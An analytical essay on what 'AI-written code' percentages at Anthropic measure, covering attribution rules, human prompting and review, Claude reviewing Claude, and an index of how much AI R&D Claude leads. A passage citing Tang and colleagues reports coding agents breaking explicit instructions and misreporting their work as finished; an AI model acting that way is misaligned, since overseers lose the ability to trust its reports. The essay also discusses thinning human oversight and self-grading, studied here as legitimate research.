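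Part of the difference between "more than 80%" in June and the "effectively 100%" that Krieger claimed in February comes from their different scopes. Gaps in attribution could also contribute. Suppose that out of 100 lines, 5 are auto-generated and the pipeline attributes 80 to Claude. To get to 99 percent through attribution alone, Claude would have to have written 94 of the other 95 lines, and the pipeline would have missed 14 of those 94, or about 15 percent of Claude's work. That's possible, since Anthropic says the software has gaps, but the company hasn't said how large they are.

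### Cases the rules handle badly

Some lines are hard to attribute even with a perfect record of what happened. The table applies four of the methods to four such cases. The answers are inferred from the rules, since nobody seems to have published a test. They assume that Claude makes the commit in every case except autocompletion, where the engineer does.

| Case | Co-author note | Matched edits | Accepted lines | Style detector |
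|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer dictates the exact code and Claude types it | Claude | Claude | Claude | Probably human |
| An engineer changes half of a line that Claude wrote | Claude | Depends on how the 20 percent rule works | Claude | Probably AI |
| An engineer accepts an autocompletion from another company's tool | Usually human | Not Claude | Not counted for Claude | AI, if it fills most of a function |
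| Claude reformats a file that an engineer wrote | Claude | Probably Claude | Claude | Probably human |

If an engineer dictates code to Claude word for word, three of the four methods credit Claude, because they record whose edit put the text in the file. Most people would call the engineer the author, as they would someone who dictates a letter. Word-for-word dictation must be rare, since typing would usually be quicker. But engineers often give instructions that settle most of what matters, such as which data to use, what order to process it in and which customers to skip. The resulting lines count the same as lines where Claude made all the choices, and the code doesn't show the effort of giving the instructions.

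The number of characters changed can be a very poor measure of how much an edit matters. Suppose Claude writes a check for whether a customer is under 18 but uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If an engineer fixes the bug by deleting the equals sign, Claude would almost certainly keep the credit. If the engineer instead gave all the variables longer names, the program would do exactly what it did before, but the difference might exceed 20 percent, and Claude would then lose credit for the whole function.

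How to count autocompleted lines depends on what the percentage is meant to measure. Anthropic's metrics track Claude, so a line from a competitor's tool is grouped with lines that people typed. At a company whose engineers use several AI tools, Claude's share would understate the AI-written share, though the difference is probably small at Anthropic.

Reformatting could distort the count the most, because one request can affect a whole file. If Claude changes the indentation of a 2,000-line file, the pull request shows 2,000 lines removed and 2,000 added. The added lines match Claude's output, and the documentation mentions no check for whether nearly identical lines were already there, so Claude would probably get credit for all of them. That's as many lines as thirteen of Cherny's average pull requests from December 2025. If Claude ran a conventional formatting program instead, its session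 might contain one short command and no edited lines, and the software might credit Claude with nothing. Moving old code from one file to another raises the same problem.

These cases would make little difference to the figure for a company whose engineers really had stopped writing code by hand. They matter more for figures between about 50 and 90 percent, where many files contain work by both engineers and Claude.

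### Why other published figures are not comparable

Google's figure looks most like Anthropic's. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75 percent of all new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives earlier figures of 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent in autumn 2025.

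Google's 75 percent in April can't be compared directly with Anthropic's "more than 80%" in May, because neither report explains how Google counts. "AI-generated" could include autocompletions, which were a big part of AI coding in 2024, and "new code" might or might not include scripts that nobody merges. If Google counts accepted suggestions, its figure could be too high for the reasons Swarmia describes, while Anthropic says its own is too low. The real gap could be several times larger than five points, or Google could be ahead.

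It is easy to confuse the share of code written by AI with the share of engineers who use AI for most of their code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) says that Meta was aiming for "similar levels" by the middle of the year, but Meta's target was for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of their code. If every engineer wrote the same amount of code and the other 35 percent used no AI, Meta could meet that target with AI writing about 49 percent of its code.

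In *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on activity across the site, GitHub instead counts pull requests that began with an agent's first draft. They made up more than 40 percent of all pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests in one month.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only agents it can detect, calls the result a floor, and doesn't claim to measure lines. A pull request counts even if an engineer replaces most of the draft or nobody merges it. But if an engineer has Claude write every line, removes the note and opens the pull request by hand, GitHub might not detect an agent. Willison raised a similar problem with an earlier count of pull requests from cloud-based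 agents, warning that it would "dramatically" undercount Claude Code.

The share of lines could be higher or lower than 40 percent. Agent-started pull requests change more than one file 87 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the rest, which suggests they may be larger. Krieger's "over 70 percent" is also a share of pull requests, in this case Anthropic's, but he didn't say whether a pull request needed one line from Claude, a first draft or all of its code to count.

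The *Science* study differs from Anthropic's figures in almost every respect. It covers open-source Python instead of a company's products, counts functions instead of lines, includes code from any AI model, and ends in December 2024, two months before Claude Code existed. Daniotti et al. are somewhat reassured that their 29 percent is close to what Microsoft and Amazon had claimed for their own code. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that count in different ways can arrive at similar numbers by chance.

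The study is still useful for checking where Anthropic's own trend starts. Anthropic puts Claude's share in the low single digits just before Claude Code launched. Google was already claiming 25 percent by then, and the *Science* study estimated 27 percent for even the most experienced US developers on GitHub. It would be strange if engineers at a company that makes language models were using AI for a tenth as much of their code as other programmers.

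A likelier explanation is that Anthropic's pipeline missed most of the AI-written code. At the time, people copied code from a chatbot into a text editor, and a system that looks for an agent's edits would have counted that code as theirs. A style detector could still recognize it. If that's right, some of the rise from almost nothing to more than 80 percent happened because Claude's work became easier to track. The rise in Claude's actual contribution would still be very large, but it may have started from something like 20 or 30 percent.

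## The prompting, correction and review behind AI-written code

The percentage of code written by AI depends only on who wrote the lines. Someone also has to specify what the code should do, plan how it will work, correct mistakes and approve the result. A person can do all of this without typing any code, and the AI-written share could still be 100 percent.

### One change from request to merge

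In this invented example, a customer complains that an export button does nothing, and an engineer fixes it with Claude Code.

| Step | Kind of work | Where a record remains | Effect on the line count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer tries several accounts and finds that the button fails only for those with over 10,000 orders | Specifying | Possibly nowhere | None |
| The engineer describes the problem to Claude and says that the file format must stay the same | Specifying | Session log | None |
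| Claude suggests two fixes and the engineer picks one | Planning | Session log | None |
| Claude writes 80 lines | Writing | Session log and code | 80 lines for Claude |
| The engineer notices that the export includes deleted customers and tells Claude to leave them out, so Claude rewrites 30 lines | Correcting | Session log | Still 80 lines for Claude |
| A second Claude warns that users could download each other's exports, and the engineer asks the first Claude to fix this | Correcting | Pull request | 10 more lines for Claude |
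| A colleague reads the change and approves it | Approving | Pull request | None |

Claude wrote all 90 merged lines, so its share is 100 percent. The engineer's prompts and the colleague's approval leave records, but a line count doesn't include them. The time people spent investigating the problem and reading the code may leave no record at all.

A person could have lowered Claude's share only by typing code. If the engineer had typed the ten-line security fix, the share would have dropped to 89 percent, even though a copy of Claude found the problem. Anthropic's tools make typing code unnecessary during review too. Anthropic explains in its training material that a reviewer can tag Claude in a pull request comment, and Claude will make the change and submit it.

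Two engineers could also get the same 90 lines in very different ways. Suppose one sends Claude fifteen prompts, specifying which file to open, what to call the new function, how many orders to load at a time and what message to show if the export fails. She reads each edit before allowing the next. The other pastes in the customer's complaint, adds "please fix this" and leaves Claude to work alone. Claude's share is 100 percent both times, but the first engineer made most of the decisions, while the second left the diagnosis, design and testing to Claude.

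Some changes at Anthropic start without even a one-sentence prompt. Cherny has said that on many mornings "Claude already has pull requests that it came up with", with screenshots showing that the new code works. According to Fortune, Claude was beginning to scan bug reports, Twitter and Slack for feature ideas.

### How customers divide the work with Claude

Anthropic has published two large studies of how people use Claude Code. Both cover users in general, who are mostly customers. The Anthropic staff whose code Krieger's figure covers may work quite differently.

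Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Researchers used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classify each as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), and attribute it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

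These averages don't show how much each decision mattered. In the export example, the choice to leave out deleted customers matters more than a dozen choices of variable names. The averages also cover work other than programming. Only about 56 percent of the sessions were mainly for writing, fixing or testing code or for coordinating other agents. In the rest, people did things like run existing software, analyze data or write documents.

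A typical session had about four rounds of prompt and response. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about 8 when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

Claude did more per prompt for people who knew their subject. The researchers had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task, which could mean knowing the accounting rules a program had to enforce rather than knowing how to program. A novice's prompt typically led to 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if there is hard evidence of success, such as passing tests or a commit. Novice sessions met that standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate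 or higher.

The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other differences between sessions. But language models judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and a user may look more expert when a session goes well, so some of the gap could come from the rating method. The user's knowledge probably still makes a real difference, and the percentage of code written by AI doesn't measure that knowledge.

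The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs call Claude Code without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity. It presumably involves less human direction, so the 70 percent figure for planning is probably too high for Claude Code use as a whole.

The other study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), came out two weeks after Krieger's appearance. It measures how long Claude Code works at a stretch before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because many new users had joined.

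Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

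Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). In both cases, a person influences the code without writing any of it.

### Sessions where the agent wrote almost everything

The most direct evidence of what people do when AI writes nearly all their code comes from outside Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. The logging tool also records which committed lines the agent wrote, so the researchers could compare the AI-written share with what the user was doing.

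In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Even in these sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46 percent of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate was about the same in sessions where people wrote more of the code themselves.

Users also discarded much of the agent's code. In the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, 65 percent of the lines it produced ended up in commits, and users decided not to commit most of the rest. An AI-written share leaves out those decisions because it counts only the code that remains.

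The developers were early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and language models did most of the classifying, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. The two studies had different users and classification methods, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

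In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 sessions in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, and misreported its own work in 23 percent, for example by saying that something was finished when it wasn't. An episode could fall into more than one group. Because 5,785 of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, this is only partly independent evidence.

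Tang and colleagues report in their abstract that 91 percent of visible resolutions required explicit correction by the user, but only 9 percent of the episodes had a visible resolution. They also couldn't see what people did outside the chat, because even detailed session logs don't record when a developer silently discards the agent's code or edits it by hand.

### How Anthropic's own staff work with it

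Anthropic's engineers have early access to new models and a lot of practice with Claude Code, so they may need to correct it less than customers do. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts.

Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work to it. They described working back and forth with Claude and checking its work, especially when the task was complex or the stakes were high. Many kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. One estimated that their job had shifted at least 70 percent toward reviewing and revising code rather than writing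 new code.

The 0 to 20 percent answer is vague. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, has five answer bands for a similar question about the following year, and 0 to 20 percent is the lowest. If the question about the present used the same bands, people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth of their work. Respondents also differed on what "fully delegate" meant. Some may have taken it to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a light check.

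The sample wasn't random, and the answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic warns that its employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Exaggeration would probably have raised the delegation figure, which is a reason to take the low figure seriously.

One month after the survey, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. That figure, if accurate, is consistent with the survey, because an engineer can have Claude write nearly every line and still feel unable to hand over most of the work without supervising it.

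The wording of such questions can change the answer a lot. Anthropic later surveyed roughly 9,700 Claude users, and about half said AI could handle at least 30 percent of their tasks, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. The headline gives the share as half of their work, but the article's breakdown supports only 30 percent. The respondents were customers, and "could handle" is a lower standard than "could fully delegate".

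The staff survey is also old by the standards of this field, since it dates from when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were Anthropic's best models. Internal transcripts already showed people giving Claude less input. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The autonomy study's one later result about staff is that the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

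By October 2026, Claude was writing all the code that Anthropic's platform engineering team needed to develop and maintain its systems, according to a talk by the team's head, Katelyn Lesse, reported in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026). The team had about 200 people that summer. Lesse said that engineers still designed the systems and verified the results. When the team moved a large codebase from Python to Rust, people designed the checks that would show whether the new version worked, and agents did most of the detailed work.

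Agents on Lesse's team could already repair tests without human involvement. Anthropic was still considering how to let them change the real codebase directly, and Lesse said engineering managers were very cautious about it. So Claude can write 100 percent of a team's code without deciding what goes into the product.

### The automated keyboard

One developer, commenting on Greenblatt's post about Amodei's 90 percent claim, said Claude Code wrote more than 90 percent of their code, but mostly as a "more heavily automated keyboard" that did what it was told under fairly close supervision. Perhaps 10 percent of the time, the developer said, Claude did something interesting on its own that reached production without heavy rewriting.

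This is one person's rough estimate. The two percentages also measure different things, so subtracting 10 from 90 doesn't show that 80 percent of the code was dictated. "Keyboard" probably understates Claude's role for most people, since in the session study Claude made about 80 percent of decisions such as which files to change. But I think the developer's main point is right: the number of lines Claude writes is very weak evidence of how much it does unprompted.

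Anthropic's own data suggest that the description fits its staff less and less. In its June 2026 article, Anthropic reported that over a year staff had steadily become less likely to correct Claude, redirect it or take over in the middle of a task, even on the hardest and least clearly defined work. On the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

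In one incident, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

The 76 percent figure has some weaknesses. Claude judged the outcomes, and a session counted as successful if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A bug that an engineer found the day after accepting the work would presumably not count against the session. People who trust Claude more may also check it less, which would reduce corrections even if the code were no better. Baumann and colleagues likewise note that users in their own data may keep more of an agent's code because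 they look at it less closely.

The measure also doesn't capture how much work went into the prompt. An engineer who spends an hour writing a detailed specification and then gets working code on the first try has needed no corrections. The term "open-ended" should rule out the most detailed specifications, but prompts could still contain plenty of guidance.

These problems probably can't explain a rise from about 26 percent to 76 percent in six months, because the judge would have had to become far more lenient, or staff far less careful, in that time. I think Anthropic's engineers were supervising Claude much less closely by mid-2026, and the earlier drop in interventions is further evidence of this. However, solving an open-ended problem is still a smaller job than leading a whole project.

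Claude's share of the code in Claude Code stayed at about 90 percent, while human correction per line seems to have dropped sharply.

### When Claude reviews Claude

Krieger probably used "scaffolds" to mean anything outside the model that limits or checks its work, such as tests, restricted permissions and code review. Krieger described only one scaffold in detail, the Claude that reviews pull requests.

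Anthropic later released a version of its internal reviewer to customers. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs this system on nearly every pull request. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings for false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. The system then posts a summary and comments on specific lines. Reviews take about 20 minutes on average.

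The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent after the company adopted the review system. The system found issues in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50 lines. It once flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken login for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

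Human approval doesn't guarantee that someone read the code carefully. The jump from 16 to 54 percent suggests that people had been approving a lot of code with problems they hadn't noticed, although many of the other 84 percent may have been fine.

Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but the actual error rate could be higher, since a busy engineer could ignore a bad finding without marking it. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The best evidence on that is a retrospective test by Anthropic, in which automated review caught about a third of the bugs that had led to earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all reached users, so catching a third of them would have been useful, but the rest would still have gotten through.

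Reviews and tests miss some bugs. Anthropic has described one in Claude Code that made Claude gradually lose track of the reasons for its actions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The change that caused it had passed multiple human and automated reviews, as well as tests.

Having the same AI write and review code is riskier if both copies tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose 100 changes each contain a bug, and the writer's own checks and the reviewer would each miss 30 of them. About 9 bugs get past both if the misses are unrelated, but if both miss exactly the same bugs, all 30 get through and the review adds nothing. The actual overlap must be somewhere between these two cases, because the reviewer finds problems in most large pull requests at a company where Claude writes most of the code. The published figures don't show how large the overlap is.

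The announcement called approval "still a human call", and InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic meant the tool to support human reviewers rather than replace them. By October, the Claude Code team was trying to cut human review time as far as it could without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that engineers have to undo), according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) described the result as several layers of automated checks and AI review, with human approval depending on risk.

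InfoQ had reported a few weeks earlier that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Cherny has also automated some of the work after review. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company Ramp, he described having Claude repeatedly check on his pull requests, fix failed tests and keep the code up to date with other people's changes.

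Addy Osmani, who co-wrote the October post, had defended this approach a few weeks earlier in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). He argued that people no longer need to read every line, as long as every change gets some review and a person owns the decision to ship it. This seems reasonable for low-risk changes if the automated checks are good. But it makes "human-approved" a weaker description than it used to be, because the person who approves a change may have read only the reviewer's summary.

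Review by Claude also affects the AI-written share directly. When Claude finds a bug in review and then fixes it, the new lines count as Claude's, whereas an engineer responding to a colleague's comment in 2024 would probably have typed the fix. But the share doesn't measure whether anyone read the code. If Claude wrote every line, the share would be 100 percent whether three engineers had studied the code or nobody had opened the file. The share of merged lines that a person read before approving them would be much more informative, but it would be hard to measure because reading leaves little record.

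## Writing the code and leading the work

Krieger was talking about products in the phrase "Claude is now writing Claude", though the words suggest that an AI is building its own successor. Claude could write all the code for those products without helping to make the next model. The share of code that Claude writes differs from the share of AI research that it leads, and Anthropic has published figures for both.

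### Product code, training code and research decisions

"Claude" can mean the app or the model that generates the app's answers. Product code is the software around the model, such as the login page or the menus in Claude Code. Training code is the software that makes the model by feeding text to thousands of chips, keeping them working together, and scoring the model's attempts at tasks. Research decisions determine what the training code should do: which data to use, which experiments to run, and whether a good result on a small model justifies an expensive attempt on a large one.

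A research decision may add almost no code to the codebase. Suppose researchers spend three weeks testing whether a model reasons better with twice as much mathematics in its training data. They discard their scripts and merge only one change, which raises the share of mathematics in a settings file from 0.05 to 0.10. If Claude types the new number, the AI-written share of that change is 100 percent.

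*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI research and development (R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Most product code falls outside that definition, because a better login page doesn't make the model more capable. Claude Code is harder to classify, since Anthropic's researchers use it in their research. CSET defines the automation of AI R&D broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up that work. This covers both a researcher who no longer writes code by hand and a lab that no longer needs human researchers, so a scale that separates the two is useful.

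### Anthropic's automation index

On September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down together, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post includes an index of how much of Anthropic's own AI R&D Claude carries out, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the index responds to concern that AI will shift from collaborating with people to leading the work, making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take.

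Anthropic borrowed its scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a paper by the research group Epoch AI. Its title refers to O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. The paper lists over sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Anthropic labels these automation levels AL0 to AL5. The table illustrates them with invented examples from one kind of work on Epoch's list, watching a training run and fixing problems as they come up.

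| Level | Epoch's name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything | An engineer watches the graphs and decides alone whether to restart the run |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change the work | The engineer asks Claude what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | Claude writes a script to plot the numbers, and the engineer looks for the fault |
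| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions | The engineer has Claude check one batch of data, reads the result and chooses what Claude should test next |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks Claude to keep the run healthy overnight, and approves the repair it works out |
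| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task with little or no human involvement | Claude finds and repairs faults for weeks without anyone checking |

Claude could write all of the code at any level from AL2 to AL5. The level rises when Claude takes over decisions, such as which possible cause to investigate first.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

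Claude led about 26 percent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the August work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none was at AL5.

At least 64 percent of the work in August was therefore at exactly AL3, so Claude still usually did large pieces of a task under close direction. The rise since February is very fast, but it may exaggerate the underlying change because the index counts work that crosses a threshold. If each piece of work had a fractional score that the judge rounded down to a whole level, and these scores followed a bell curve, the August figures would imply an average of about 3.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. With the same standard deviation in February and only 1 percent of work above 4, the average would have been about 2.8. An increase of roughly 0.9 of a level could therefore raise the share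 of work above 4 from 1 percent to 26 percent.

The real scores may not follow a bell curve, but a lot of work probably did sit just below AL4 and cross it within a few months. Claude won't necessarily take over another 25 points every half-year, since the next half-level could add much more.

The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. If all 378 specific kinds of task counted equally, 26 percent would be about 98 of them, and less than 1 percent would be three at most. Restarting crashed jobs would then count as much as deciding which model design to scale up. Weighting by hours of human work or by importance would give different percentages, though people may not agree on which tasks are important.

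### Two figures for February 2026

Krieger's percentage and the earliest value of the index describe the same company in the same month.

| | Krieger's statement | The index for February |
|---|---|---|
| Body of work | Most of Anthropic's products | Anthropic's AI R&D |
| What Claude has to do | Write the code | Do most of a task from a general request |
| Who made the judgment | Krieger | A Claude model |
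| Date of publication | February 3, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |
| Result | "effectively 100%" | Under 1 percent |

The difference between products and research explains only a small part of the gap. A few days before the summit, Anthropic's spokesperson had said that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code across the whole company, which includes its research teams. Unless those teams were very different from everyone else, Claude was already writing a lot of research code while leading almost none of the research.

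Most of the gap comes from the difference between writing code and leading the work. At AL3, by Epoch's definition, a person "still makes calls and stitches things together", but that person doesn't have to write any code. If an engineer spent all of February on AL3 work and Claude wrote every line, the AI-written share would be 100 percent and the share of work led by Claude would be zero, even if both figures covered the same tasks.

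The February value is weaker evidence than the August one. Anthropic drew its list of tasks from July records, so the February value is almost certainly a reconstruction, based on Claude's judgment of how staff had done similar work five months earlier. The list may omit February tasks that had disappeared by July. It may also include tasks that became common only because Claude could now do them, which would make the rise steeper. Supervising a large group of agents is a likely example of work that barely existed in February.

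A detailed record from the time would have been useful. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D, found that the evidence didn't adequately support the argument, and considered the staff survey weak evidence. Anthropic released the index's February value four months after that review.

The other weakness is that Claude graded its own role. As with code review, a second copy of Claude is a weak check if both copies share a bias. A judge working from the records would probably also tend to give Claude too much credit, because nearly everything an agent does is logged, while a researcher may decide a project's direction over lunch and write nothing down.

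If so, the share of work that Claude led in February was even closer to zero, and the gap between it and Krieger's figure would be wider. An error in the other direction would have to be very large to close that gap. Even if the judge missed nine-tenths of the work that Claude led, the true figure would still have been under 10 percent.

The share of code Claude wrote and the share of work it led were closer by August but still far apart. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, as quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The index had Claude leading 26 percent of AI R&D that same month, so this comparison doesn't rely on a retrospective estimate.

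### Outside views of the index

Epoch AI calls the ratings on its scale "quite subjective" and presents the whole list as a first attempt. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is particularly blurry, because a person at AL3 gives "close human direction" while a person at AL4 supervises and "course-corrects". If an engineer corrects Claude four times in an afternoon, either description could fit. A judge that put such cases at AL3 might report far less than 26 percent.

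Epoch also warns that a list based on how people do research could miss automation that happens in a different way. For example, people write memos to tell colleagues what they have learned, but AI systems might share results some other way. Claude could then take over the research while the task "write a memo" stayed at AL2 or disappeared.

EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) points out that the index doesn't compare Claude's performance with that of human researchers. Claude might lead a task because it does better work than anyone on staff, or because it does somewhat worse work but finishes in ten minutes. The article also reports an objection from the investor Ben Horowitz, who set four conditions for a cycle of models building better models. Training would have to become faster and use less computing power, and the models would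 have to become more capable and keep improving from one generation to the next. Horowitz said none of these conditions held yet. His objection applies more to talk of self-improving AI than to the index, which also found no fully autonomous work.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes a very different test, based on how much progress would slow if the people left. Cotra would call AI R&D fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its rate of progress. An earlier milestone is reached when AI could make any progress at all by itself.

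Cotra's question can't be answered from the index. Claude leads 26 percent of the work, but this AL4 work still needs someone to make the request and approve the result. If those people left and no AI could replace them, the 26 percent might stop along with everything else. The figure therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of Anthropic's progress would continue without staff.

METR has come closest to checking Anthropic's position from the inside, although its main question was how much AI speeds up the company's progress. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most. This agrees with the absence of AL5 work in the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of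 the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can check only some of the reasoning.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like the index. They would help most by having people rate a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. If the two sets of ratings largely agreed, the self-grading would be much less of a concern.

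### Whether AI will choose the goals

In June 2026, Anthropic said its staff still set the goals in both engineering and research. Claude could find its own method for solving a vague engineering problem, and it could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was much worse at choosing what to work on. Anthropic gave "What should the team build next quarter?" as an example of a question for its most senior people.

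Claude's strongest results come from work where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, which defines what counts as an improvement.

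In a less restricted project, also from April, Anthropic tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability each team could recover. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. This looks like AL4 on Epoch's scale.

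If choosing goals matters most, Claude could lead a growing share of tasks and still be unable to drive AI progress by itself. Anthropic raises this objection to its own evidence and gives two replies. First, it says that breakthroughs are rare and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Second, it says that research judgment may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later gains, like explaining why a joke is funny.

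Anthropic has some direct evidence for the second reply. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51 percent of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64 percent. The margin of error on each figure is about 8 or 9 points.

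Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because it chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions and 10 are detours. Claude would improve on about 6 of those 10. If it also chose worse than the researcher in a fifth of the other 90, it would make 18 decisions worse, and the project would go worse if Claude made all the decisions. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgment is improving than that it has caught up with the researchers'.

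The reply about incremental progress is only partly convincing. Anthropic says that progress depends largely on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. But if computing power limits the number of experiments, each badly chosen one wastes computing power, so good judgment becomes more valuable. Researchers still make many choices about what to try next between breakthroughs.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October 2026 test that gives some idea of how far AI had to go. AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

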